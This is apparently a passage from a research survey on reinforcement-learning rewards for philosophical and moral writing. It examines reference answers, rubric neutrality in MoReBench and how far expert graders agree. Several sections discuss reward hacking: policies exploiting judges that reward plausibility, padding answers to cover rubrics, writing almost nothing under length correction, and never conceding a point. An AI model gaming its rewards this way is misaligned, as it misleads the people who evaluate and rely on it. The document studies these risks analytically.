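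*Writing-RL* and *R²-Write* both credit pairwise comparison for much of their success. In *Writing-RL*, though, the pairwise judge had a reference and the pointwise judge didn't, so the gap between them (86.98 against 84.50) could come from the pairwise format or from the reference. The comparison in *R²-Write* has the same ambiguity.

### Checking against a hidden source

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave the judge a passage that the policy never saw. The team started from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A large model wrote questions about each document and, for each question, a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria with required elements and expected keywords. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered from the question alone, and a smaller judge graded the answer using the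 rubric and the passage.

On held-out questions, the model scored 26.1% before training, 41.8% after imitating example answers and 71.7% after GRPO. The same judge model supplied the training reward and these scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out reward hacking. They ran the training once and didn't compare the judge's scores with human judgements.

Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, or about 16 more correct answers out of 198. This is some independent evidence, but the starting score is about what guessing would give on four options, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to handle the format. Gains on two mathematics tests were smaller, at 0.9 and 2.8 points.

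Requiring the document's points makes sense when the question is what the document found. But if the question is whether a thesis is true, the same design would reproduce the four-objection rubric, and the expected keywords could even penalise an answer for putting a listed objection in unfamiliar words. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* warns against using its method when quality is holistic or when only experts could specify the criteria.

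A hidden source could still be very useful in philosophy if it were Kant's text instead of an essay on Kant. The judge could then check whether the text contradicts any view the policy attributes to Kant, without needing a list of approved arguments.

### Making the reference text more probable

The fourth use needs no judge. The policy reasons about the question, and the reward measures how much that reasoning helps a model predict the reference answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, remove the policy's own answer, put the reference in its place, and compute

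$$\hat{r} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p'_t\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reference, $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ after its reasoning, and $p'_t$ is the probability without the reasoning. The formula averages the probabilities because multiplying them would let one unexpected token dominate. If a three-token reference has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

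On seven reasoning benchmarks with known answers, the resulting model averaged 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a model trained with a rule-based answer check. With an essay, the reward would not depend on the essay the policy wrote. Reasoning that leads to the fifth objection would earn no reward unless it also made the other four easier to predict.

A reward equal to the probability of the reference answer is also practically zero when the reference is long, whatever the policy does. If each token of a 500-token reference essay has a probability of 0.5, the whole essay has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁰. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) found that models trained with such a reward learned almost nothing about predicting mathematical proofs.

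Using the logarithm of the probability worked, but only as well as ordinary imitation. It also nearly eliminated the reasoning, which shrank from 474 tokens to 9 when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on proofs. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the predictions worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier study eventually beat imitation on long answers with about ten times as much training, so the loss of reasoning may not be inevitable.

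Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, got better results by separating the planner from the writer. The policy reads a summary of a novel so far, with a short synopsis of the next chapter, and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the chapter that the novelist really wrote:

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right) \times 100$$

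Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a helpful plan gives a positive $I$. The reward, called VR-CLI, rises in steps from 0 for almost no improvement to 1 for an improvement of at least 2%. After training, the frozen model writes new chapters from the policy's plans.

People who worked in creative writing preferred these chapters to ones written without a plan an estimated 76.5% of the time, and to ones from an untrained planner 64.7% of the time. Each estimate comes from about 20 comparisons, so the second preference could easily be due to chance. Across 60 comparisons, $I$ correlated with people's preferences at 0.33, which makes it a useful but fairly weak guide to them.

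A plan for an excellent chapter unlike the novelist's would still receive no reward. This probably does little harm here, since in early tests people almost always preferred the novelist's chapter to the model's. The harm should grow as a policy improves, because more of its departures from the reference will be good.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a penalty for plans that also make a random chapter from another book more likely. This should discourage generic plans, but it gives no credit for a good alternative.

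### What references are good for

References make judges more accurate. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as pairwise judges on five sets of human preferences. With a reference and instructions for using it, the judges chose the answer people preferred 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt with no reference. The judges also agreed with each other more often (81.4% against 76.6%).

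References also helped in training. Shi and colleagues trained two small models on the models' judgements of their own answers. Judging with references raised the models' scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with judging without them. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, training with rubrics written from a reference also produced a better policy than training with rubrics written without one.

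But some of the instructions that Shi and colleagues give their judge would penalise new arguments directly. They tell it to discourage content that goes beyond the reference and to consider how closely an answer matches it. This may be sensible for a request to summarise a text, but for the promise question it would make the fifth objection a fault, even in a pairwise comparison. Adding a reference to an older prompt without such detailed instructions gave 74.0%, so most of the improvement depended on telling the judge how to use the reference. The experiment doesn't show how much depended on these particular instructions.

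References also help judges catch errors that sound plausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that judges without a reference measure how plausible an answer is instead of whether it's correct, and that a policy can learn to exploit this. Making the judge answer the question itself first cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works when there is one correct answer to compare against. On the promise question, the judge's own answer would become another reference, and objections missing from it could score lower.

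Judges also often score answers too high when they have no reference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), some judges gave even the rejected answers in preference data an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. With any judge, inflated scores matter under GRPO only when they narrow the gap between good and bad answers.

### One new argument, or a hundred similar essays

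Penalising a new argument lowers the score of a single essay, whereas losing variety means the policy writes similar essays when it answers the same prompt a hundred times. Training on the four-objection rubric would probably cause both, since the policy would learn to list the same four points in every response, but either can happen without the other.

If the rubric gave full marks for any one of the four objections, a policy could keep writing about all four and still learn never to raise a fifth. A judge with no reference could score the fifth objection highest, and the policy could then learn to raise only that one every time. Even a slight preference can cause this, because GRPO magnifies small differences when a group's scores are close together.

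The blog essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that training on an AI judge of philosophical quality would pull a model towards whatever the judge already believes. This is a plausible prediction rather than a measured result, and removing the reference answer wouldn't prevent this effect. The essay also reports that studies find diversity falls at every stage of training after the first. It cautions that part of the loss is just bad answers disappearing, and that most measurements count words and phrasings, so they can't distinguish a model with fewer ideas from one that expresses the same ideas in fewer ways.

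Gurung and Lapata's results illustrate the second caution. In chapters by a model trained to imitate the novels, 23.7% of the words were distinct, compared with 32.7% for the untrained model and 33.2% with the VR-CLI planner. So the planner avoided the repetitive prose that imitation caused, but these figures don't measure whether its plans for the same chapter differed from one another. To measure this kind of variety in essays on promises, someone would have to group the objections in a hundred responses by content and count the groups before and after training.

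The blog essay suggests that training often makes ideas less likely without deleting them, so asking for several candidate answers or sampling many times may recover some of the lost variety. This helps only if the person or model choosing among the samples recognises the good one.

### Leaving room for a new objection

Using several references makes it less likely that a good argument is missing from all of them. If a tenth of good essays raise the fifth objection, one reference has a 10% chance of including it, and five independent references have a 41% chance of including it at least once. Five essays by the same model would probably have a lower chance, because they tend to repeat each other. The rubric also has to give full credit for matching any one reference. If it merged two lists of four different objections into eight criteria, an essay that raised all four objections from one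 list would get only half the score.

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of medical questions that have more than one valid answer, many with reference answers from several doctors. Judge models' scores correlated with experts' ratings better than measures of word overlap did, but the correlation was only about 0.4 for the best judges on the English questions. These figures don't show how much the extra references helped, and *CLEV* (2025) found that judges had trouble with multiple reference answers even on trivia questions, where the references were mostly different names for the same thing.

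Another option is to tell the judge that the reference is only one way to succeed. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), judges of mathematics see a reference solution but may accept other valid methods. The promise rubric could give full marks for "one of these four objections, or another at least as strong". However, a mathematics judge can check the final answer against the reference even when the method differs, while the judge of the fifth objection would have to assess its strength without such a check. If the judge is too lenient, any unusual objection will earn full marks, and the policy will learn to write strange ones.

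General criteria, such as "raises an objection that would defeat the thesis if sound", avoid the list but require the same ability from the judge. For creative writing, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between human reviewers' scores and a model judge's, and concludes that such judges don't reliably detect creative ideas.

A judge can also use a reference to assess originality. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) has a judge compare a text with a reference on 14 tests, including tests of originality, using a scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". A text can then score higher by departing from the reference, but the judge still has to distinguish an original argument from one that is merely different.

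None of the experiments described here used philosophical writing, and none isolated how much a reference lowers the score of a good answer that differs from it. A developer could measure this fairly cheaply. Philosophers would choose pairs of strong essays that attack the same thesis with different arguments. The judge would then grade each essay three times: without a reference, with the other essay as the reference, and with a reference that makes the same argument. If scores fell only when the reference made a different argument, the judge would be penalising the difference.

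## Can a rubric for ethics or philosophy avoid taking sides?

A rubric can be unfair to a good argument even if its criteria don't come from a reference essay. People who write criteria for a moral question usually have a view on it, and a criterion can favour that view in three ways. It can require a particular conclusion, it can require a consideration that is relevant only under some moral theories, or its weight can rank considerations in an order that only some theories support. Rubric writers can usually avoid requiring a conclusion, but they may be unable to avoid a disputed ranking, because any set of weights ranks the considerations.

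### Three ways to take sides

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes a dilemma about a climbing team near a Himalayan summit. At the summit, Maya, a physiologist, could collect data that might lead to treatments for hypoxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness, including mild confusion. If the team turns back, it loses its only chance this season. The criteria in the next table are invented.

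| How it takes sides | Criterion | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a conclusion | "Concludes that the team should turn back" | Anyone with a good argument for going on |
| Requires a disputed consideration | "Counts the total benefit to future patients in favour of going on" | A follower of T. M. Scanlon, whose theory compares individual people's complaints and doesn't add up benefits across people |
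| Ranks considerations by weight | +3 for the benefit to patients, +1 for what the leader owes Alex | A Kantian, who might reverse the weights |

A milder wording, "mentions the benefit to future patients", would let a follower of Scanlon earn the mark while explaining why the benefit doesn't settle the matter. An essay that argued its case without mentioning the benefit would still lose the mark.

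Two philosophers could agree on four criteria, none of which requires a particular conclusion, and still weight them differently because one cares most about outcomes and the other about duties.

| Criterion | Outcome weight | Duty weight | Essay X | Essay Y | Essay Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the data could help patients | 3 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Considers the danger to the rest of the team | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
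| Explains what the leader owes Alex | 2 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether Alex, who is confused, can agree to go on | 1 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Score with outcome weights | | | 6/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 |
| Score with duty weights | | | 3/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |

Essay X falls from first to last, and its GRPO advantage falls from +1.07 to −1.34. Equal weights would tie all three essays, but treating the four considerations as equally important is also a moral position. Equal weighting also depends on how the rubric's writer divides the criteria. Splitting the danger to the team into three criteria would give that consideration three times the weight of each of the others.

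### How MoReBench tries to stay neutral

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64% of them with doctorates and 83% from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. Every dilemma ends in a choice between two actions, and the person or AI facing it has reasons for both.

The experts' criteria had to be theory-neutral, covering the relevant considerations without relying on any moral theory. They also had to be general enough that most good responses would meet them, whatever their line of argument. Each criterion got a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert then reviewed the rubric, with instructions to remove criteria that assumed claims many moral philosophers reject and to check whether similar criteria together carried too much weight. The research team reviewed the result.

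This procedure addresses all three ways of taking sides, but the published rubric for the climbing dilemma still leans towards outcomes. Seven of its 20 criteria, worth 17 of the 45 positive points, reward mentioning particular consequences, such as lost grant funding or damaged reputations. The duty of care to a teammate appears only as an example in a list of moral issues, and no criterion covers what Alex wants. A response also loses three points for a "categorical claim" that one option is universally correct. Depending on how the judge applies this penalty, a Kantian could lose points for arguing that nobody may ever risk a teammate's life for research.

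Chiu and colleagues tested whether people could apply the criteria consistently by having two experts mark the same responses to 100 dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement about whether a response meets a criterion, but it does not show that the criterion is right. Two graders can agree that an essay never mentions grant funding and disagree about whether it should.

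More than 90% of the criteria have positive weights, so long responses have an advantage, as they do with medical rubrics. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second, length-corrected score:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{average score} \times \frac{1000}{\text{average length in characters}}$$

The correction lowers a model's score from 60 to 30 if its responses are 2,000 characters long. The largest model came first in four of the five model families tested with the correction, and in none without it.

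### What the neutrality test can show

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one of the two conclusions. They chose 30 dilemmas and randomly assigned a conclusion to each. Six experts wrote essays of about 500 words defending those conclusions, and five others wrote strong essays defending the opposite ones. The first group's strong essays scored 0.53 on average and the second group's 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce (*t*(58) = −0.59, *p* = 0.56). They conclude that the rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another.

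Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest bias. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported *t*, is roughly −0.09 to +0.05.

The random assignment is a more serious problem. Suppose every rubric gave an unfair bonus of 0.2 to one of its two conclusions. By chance, the first group would defend the favoured conclusion in about half of the dilemmas, and the second group would defend it in the rest. The bonus would raise both groups' averages by about the same amount, so the test would probably find no difference even if every rubric were badly biased. Adding more dilemmas would only bring the two averages closer together.

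A better test would compare scores within each dilemma. A researcher could take two strong essays for each conclusion and check whether scores differ more between essays with opposite conclusions than between essays with the same conclusion. If they do, the rubrics probably favor some conclusions over others.

The test also couldn't detect bias between moral theories, because the writers of strong essays were instructed not to subscribe to any theory. No essay was committed to utilitarianism or Kantianism. Strong essays also had to weigh competing values and acknowledge complexity, much as the rubrics require.

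### Are the criteria too narrow?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates models because many of its criteria break its own rule that criteria should be general. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite any that fitted only one line of argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each rewrite. The process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. In a dilemma about a patient deciding whether to take medication, one original criterion required the response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires it to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

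With the rewritten rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, reached 89.0, close to GPT-5.4 (89.9) and above Claude Sonnet 4 (84.2).

The 44% figure depends heavily on the judge. Zhu and Lazar compared three judges on 100 dilemmas and found GPT-5.4 the strictest. All three agreed in rejecting only 23.8% of the human criteria, compared with 5.8% of the criteria written by models. The human criteria do seem narrower, but the judges were also models and may be biased toward the way models phrase things.

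Broader criteria are also easier to meet. The average score of three strong models rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and stayed at about 87 on the unchanged ones. This is good evidence that narrow wording had lowered the scores, but weak evidence that the models reason well, because a criterion that almost every response meets can't distinguish good reasoning from bad.

Zhu and Lazar state that their check doesn't cover theory-neutrality, so the rewriting also leaves open the question of taking sides. A general criterion can still favour one theory. For example, if most good essays on the climbing dilemma discuss consequences, a criterion about consequences is general, but it suits utilitarians best. The generality rule also means that an unusual argument gets no credit for being unusual, as with the fifth objection to the promise thesis.

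### Listing considerations and weighing them

Zhu and Lazar also had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had. Rubrics by three leading models covered 83.6–89.0% of the human criteria by weight, but the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68–72 on those criteria. Rubrics by four small models covered 81–86%, and their answers scored 53–58. It seems reasonable to conclude, as Zhu and Lazar do, that models can identify most of the relevant considerations but don't put them all into one answer.

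This measure favors long lists, though, because it doesn't penalize irrelevant items. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They asked models to recover the premises or conclusions of arguments taken from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and penalized wrong guesses. Models often offered three to six conclusions for an argument that had one. In one set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered about 80% of the right claims, but only about a third of the claims it listed were right. Telling models how many premises to give raised four models' scores from about 0.5 to between 0.60 and 0.68, which supports Zhu and Lazar's broader point that the format of a test can hide a model's ability.

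A writer can know the relevant considerations without knowing how to weigh them. One essay on the climbing dilemma might list Alex's safety, the research, the grant and Maya's opinion, then conclude that "on balance" the team should turn back. Another might mention only Alex and the research, but argue that a leader may impose a serious risk only on someone able to accept it, and that because Alex is too confused to do so, the value of the research can't justify going on. The second essay covers fewer considerations but explains why one overrides the other.

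Zhu and Lazar accept part of this. They say that writing a rubric differs from organising an answer, and that rubrics can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning behind it. They still conclude from the scores on the rewritten rubrics that models can weigh considerations. The climbing rubric shows why those scores are weak support for that conclusion. Its seven criteria about consequences are all labelled "logical process", which is meant to cover how considerations combine, yet a response can meet most of them just by stating a consequence.

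Considerations found only in the models' rubrics also outnumbered those found only in the experts' rubrics by 2.26 to 1. Almost half of the models' extra considerations concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write about a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations, only the experts' rubric included the points that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the other band members may be blameless. The model's additions included consulting an editor, which is sensible advice. But the experts' two points could change the conclusion, and the generality rule discourages such specific points.

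A human baseline would help to interpret all these scores. The expert essays in the neutrality test provide a rough one, but their score of 0.53 is ambiguous because the formula in *MoReBench* ranges from −1 to 1, while the text describes a scale from 0 to 100. The essays may have earned either 53% or about 77% of the available weight. If they earned 53%, small models outscore trained philosophers, and the rubrics probably reward coverage more than quality.

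### Grading the defence instead of the view

Philosophy departments regularly grade essays they disagree with. The University of Washington's *Qualifying Paper Rubric* requires a clear thesis, premises that support it and replies to likely objections, especially published ones. It doesn't specify which theses are true. Students must also respond to objections from a faculty reader. For example, if a student argues that a team must turn back whenever a member's life is at risk, the reader might object that no expedition could then leave base camp. The rubric accepts three kinds of reply.

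| Acceptable reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Change the view so that the objection no longer applies | Limit the thesis to risks that the climber can't knowingly accept |
| Bite the bullet, and explain why the view is still preferable | Accept that most such expeditions are wrong |
| Explain why the objection matters less than it seems | Argue that the risk at base camp is too small to count |

The rubric is procedurally neutral because it grades how a student defends a view, whatever the view is. A developer using GRPO would have to decide how many points of clarity make up for a missing reply, a decision faculty avoid by writing comments instead of giving scores. The rubric isn't neutral about everything, because it requires a paper to make a clear philosophical "move" by the standards of its subfield. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which often avoids stating a thesis, might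 well fail that requirement.

Procedural criteria also leave more to the judge. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "constitutive" criteria, which contain the knowledge needed to apply them, from "presupposing" ones, which rely on the judge's own knowledge. "Says that Alex is too confused to consent" is close to constitutive. "Answers the strongest objection" is presupposing, because the judge has to decide which objection is strongest, and a utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about that. *QUBRIC* recommends constitutive criteria because they make the judge's job easier. In ethics, however, a constitutive criterion tends to write one side's view into the rubric, while a presupposing one makes the score depend on the judge's own view.

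In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) developed a procedurally neutral way to score ethical reasoning. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and let them reach any verdict. A judge identified the type of argument each model used, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. Two judges then scored whether the model's answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion. Since the questions depend on the argument, a utilitarian defence isn't marked down for leaving out Kantian considerations. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time about whether a defence had failed, but because failures were rare, judges flagging defences at random at the same rate would have agreed about 70% of the time.

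The judges also rated commitment stability, or whether a model kept to its position under questioning. Henselmans and colleagues left this rating out of the overall score because changing one's mind can be the right response to a good objection. But it still affects the score indirectly. Stability correlated with sufficiency at 0.49, and more heavily qualified defences tended to score lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest stability, at 0.53, and failed in 54.8% of its defences, while GPT-5.4 had 0.90 and failed in 1.0%. Claude may have backed down too easily, or it may have conceded points in response to good questions. Henselmans and colleagues say their rubric can't separate justified retreats from unjustified ones. Washington's faculty can in principle make that distinction, because they read the objection and decide whether it deserved a concession.

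### When the rubric becomes a reward

A slight bias in a rubric that changes a benchmark score by a few points can steer the policy when the rubric is used for training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*. They trained two small models on MoReBench's rubrics, using a judge trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the public dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.53 with GRPO and to 0.67 with DAPO, a related algorithm.

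Their reward also changed the balance between the criteria:

$$r = \frac{\text{positive weight met}}{\text{total positive weight}} - \frac{\text{negative weight triggered}}{\text{total negative weight}}$$

The climbing rubric has only two negative criteria, each worth −3. Under this formula, a categorical claim lowers the score by 0.5, as much as missing half of the positive points, whereas the benchmark's own scoring subtracts only 3 points out of 51. The formula therefore makes the penalty much larger relative to the positive criteria, even though the experts' weights are unchanged.

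Zhang, Liu and colleagues summarised six answers to one dilemma from policies trained with three algorithms. In the dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities or expose its flaws. All six answers analyse the situation, list the pros and cons of both options, and recommend a tactful but honest review along with a private message to the brand. These include the answers from an algorithm designed to encourage variety.

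The paper suggests that good moral answers may be less varied than good mathematical solutions. The rubrics could also explain the lack of variety, since a compromise lets a response cover both sides and reach a conclusion without making a categorical claim. If so, a rubric that was neutral between the two options could still train a policy to avoid choosing either. Six answers to one question can't settle this, especially as the paper doesn't show what the models wrote before training. It also reports no human grading, so the higher scores may reflect better reasoning or just better coverage of the rubrics.

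*QUBRIC* gives another reason to question what such scores measure. Rubric training on general instructions, which were not chosen to include moral dilemmas, raised a model's MoReBench score from 50.7 to 56.6. Better reasoning could explain some of that gain, but a general habit of covering what rubrics tend to list would also raise the score.

Other features that are reasonable in a benchmark would cause trouble in a reward:

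- **Length correction:** Avoiding every fault earns about 10% of the weight on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer applied the correction to each answer, a harmless 100-character answer that met no positive criterion would score about 0.98, so the policy would learn to write almost nothing.
- **Broad criteria:** If nearly every answer meets the rewritten criteria, most answers in a group will tie.
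- **Scores for defended arguments:** A policy could learn never to concede anything, because qualified claims tend to score lower.

Developers could also declare which side a rubric takes. Chiu and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for 150 dilemmas, each based on one of five named theories, including Kant's, Bentham's and Scanlon's. A developer could name the theory in the prompt and reward the policy for arguing well within it. The policy would then practise several kinds of moral argument, and no single rubric would have to rank them. But there would be no rubric for an essay arguing that all five theories are wrong, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues' judge agreed with GPT-5 only 69% of the time on the theory-based rubrics, compared with 87% on the ordinary ones.

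## How far do expert graders of philosophy agree?

A developer has to compare a judge model's scores with people's ratings to find out whether it can recognise a good philosophical argument. This comparison is of little use if experts rate the same argument very differently. The most direct evidence on how far they agree comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of rated objections on philosophy and similar subjects. Its raters agreed fairly well, especially after long discussions, but they were a small group of colleagues, and one of them rated almost everything.

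### Rating objections instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) starts from the premise that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. Philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that the trolley problem is a sensible objection to a utilitarian who hasn't addressed it, and that puzzles about infinite utility hardly matter to one who defends the theory only for finite cases. Each item in the LMCA dataset therefore pairs a text that states or defends a position with an objection to that position, and experts rate the objection.

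The dataset has grown since the paper. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the later version.

| | Paper, September 2025 | Release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Objections | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Objections rated by Emery Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |

The raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

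| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the objection is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort |
| Dead weight | What share of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
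| Single issue | Whether it presses one point or several independent ones |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the objection refutes. Suppose an essay defends breaking promises to help strangers and illustrates its thesis with a drowning child. An objection that only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it might get 1 for centrality and 0.6 for strength, so it refutes 60% of the position. An objection that the drowning example is unrealistic might get 0.1 for centrality and 0.9 for strength, so it refutes 9%. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall rating. A perfect refutation that is full of waffle and mistakes may get only 0.5.

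Adding a bad argument to a good one usually leaves the product unchanged, though it lowers correctness. This is reasonable for measuring how seriously the arguments threaten a position. As a reward, however, the product would encourage a policy to list many objections, since one good one is usually enough, so a developer would need the other dimensions too.

Three raters agreed closely on two objections to an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is wrong because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The second objection is that the second premise is the normative one, since it implies that people ought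 to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Both objections open with the same sentence, so the raters were clearly responding to the reasoning that followed.

### The agreement test

To measure agreement more systematically, four people rated the same 52 objections to 19 positions, while a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totaling 7 to 8 hours, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

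Cooper and colleagues then computed how far each rater's ratings were from the average of the final ratings. The table gives the range across raters.

| | Objections that everyone rated | All 52 objections |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.064–0.149 | 0.081–0.127 |
| Ratings after discussion | 0.044–0.065 | 0.058–0.069 |

The best model in the paper was 0.169 away from the experts' eventual consensus on the full set, so even before they talked, the experts were closer to that consensus than any model was.

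These distances slightly understate how much the raters disagree, because each person's final rating is part of the average. With four raters, someone's distance from the group's average on any dimension is only three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. The measure also combines overall ratings with dimensions on which people rarely differ. In one case below, two raters were 0.57 apart overall but only 0.40 apart on the combined measure. Direct comparisons between two people gave larger figures. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of 209 objections were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, and the other two main raters were 0.151 and 0.159 from hers.

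Agreement looks better on the order of objections to the same position, which is closer to what GRPO uses. Cooper and colleagues penalise each pair of objections in the wrong order by the difference between the two reference ratings. The initial ratings had an average penalty of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, while random scores get 0.173 on the full dataset. The margins of error are wide, though, and misordering two nearly equal objections adds little to the penalty.

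Most of the large disagreements ended with no two raters more than 0.3 apart, but three stayed larger. A gap of 0.3 is still large on a scale where 0.5 means a significant problem for the position and 1 means a refutation.

- **Interpretation:** The raters read a text differently and went on finding each other's readings implausible.
- **Intuition:** The position holds that poverty makes nobody less free, because only active interference can do that. The objection compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes them just after birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. It got 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.
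- **What the position already concedes:** The position wants the state to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. It got 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A rater who assumes that anyone proposing this has already considered that right will give the objection little credit.

### Why experts disagreed

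Differences in interpretation were probably the biggest source of persistent disagreement across the dataset. One position is a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs (beliefs about who or where one is), and the group debated what its main conclusion was, even though Oesterheld was one of the raters. Whether an objection to the post's opening assumption is central or marginal depends on how one reads the post.

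Vague objections caused similar trouble. An expert who already knows a good point may read it into an objection that only hints at it. Some model-written objections made a correct point and then gave an example that showed a misunderstanding of it, and raters disagreed about how much credit the correct point deserved. GPT-4o-mini similarly gave medical answers credit for things they left unstated. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions that require more detailed objections, because an empty text is harder to mistake for a sophisticated argument than for a simple one.

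Raters also have to decide what background to assume when they judge an objection. In one example, the position is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection relies on person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone. Many people find such views attractive at first, so the objection looks fairly strong. It looks weaker to a rater who considers the known arguments against those views, and the group didn't always agree on how much weight to give those arguments.

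Differences in intuition mattered less than differences in interpretation. In the test, raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was right still agreed closely on the objection's strength, which is the best support for the dataset's premise. The premise fails when a position rests entirely on a disputed claim, such as that God exists, and the objection simply denies that claim, because raters can't rate the objection without taking a side.

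Some disagreements came from mistakes unrelated to philosophy. Large gaps in correctness ratings often arose because a grader had misjudged the share of true statements, and these were easy to settle. Cooper's initial ratings were 0.123 from the final average, and the distance fell to 0.077 after she rechecked most of them, before any discussion. She could consult model judges while rechecking, but thought this helped little compared with a second look.

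### How markers agree on essays

LMCA's raters had a long rubric and spent about 5 to 15 minutes on even a short position and objection, whereas ordinary marking is quicker and looser. In *Judgment calls* (Attwood, 2008), ten British philosophers marked the same first-year essay on Descartes. Eight gave it 53, 56, 58, 60, 60, 60, 63 and 66 out of 100, one gave it 17 out of 20, and one gave it zero.

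The marker who gave the zero did so for plagiarism, and was the only one to notice that the essay paraphrased a common textbook at length. A philosopher who reviewed the results called the zero astute, while another marker thought it too harsh even after seeing the copied passages. So the outlying mark reflected a real problem, and nine similar marks wouldn't have shown that the essay was the student's own work.

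Several markers found the other results reassuring, but one essay can't show whether they would rank a whole class in the same order. White, in *Double Marking versus Monitoring Examinations*, describes a study of that question in the philosophy department at Leeds, where two examiners marked each script. He was recalling the results from memory years later. Most pairs of examiners fell into one of three patterns:

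- The most common was a systematic difference, usually because one examiner was more generous.
- Next came near-identical marks.
- Least common, but frequent enough to worry him, were marks with no intelligible relation. One pair's marks had a statistically significant negative correlation.

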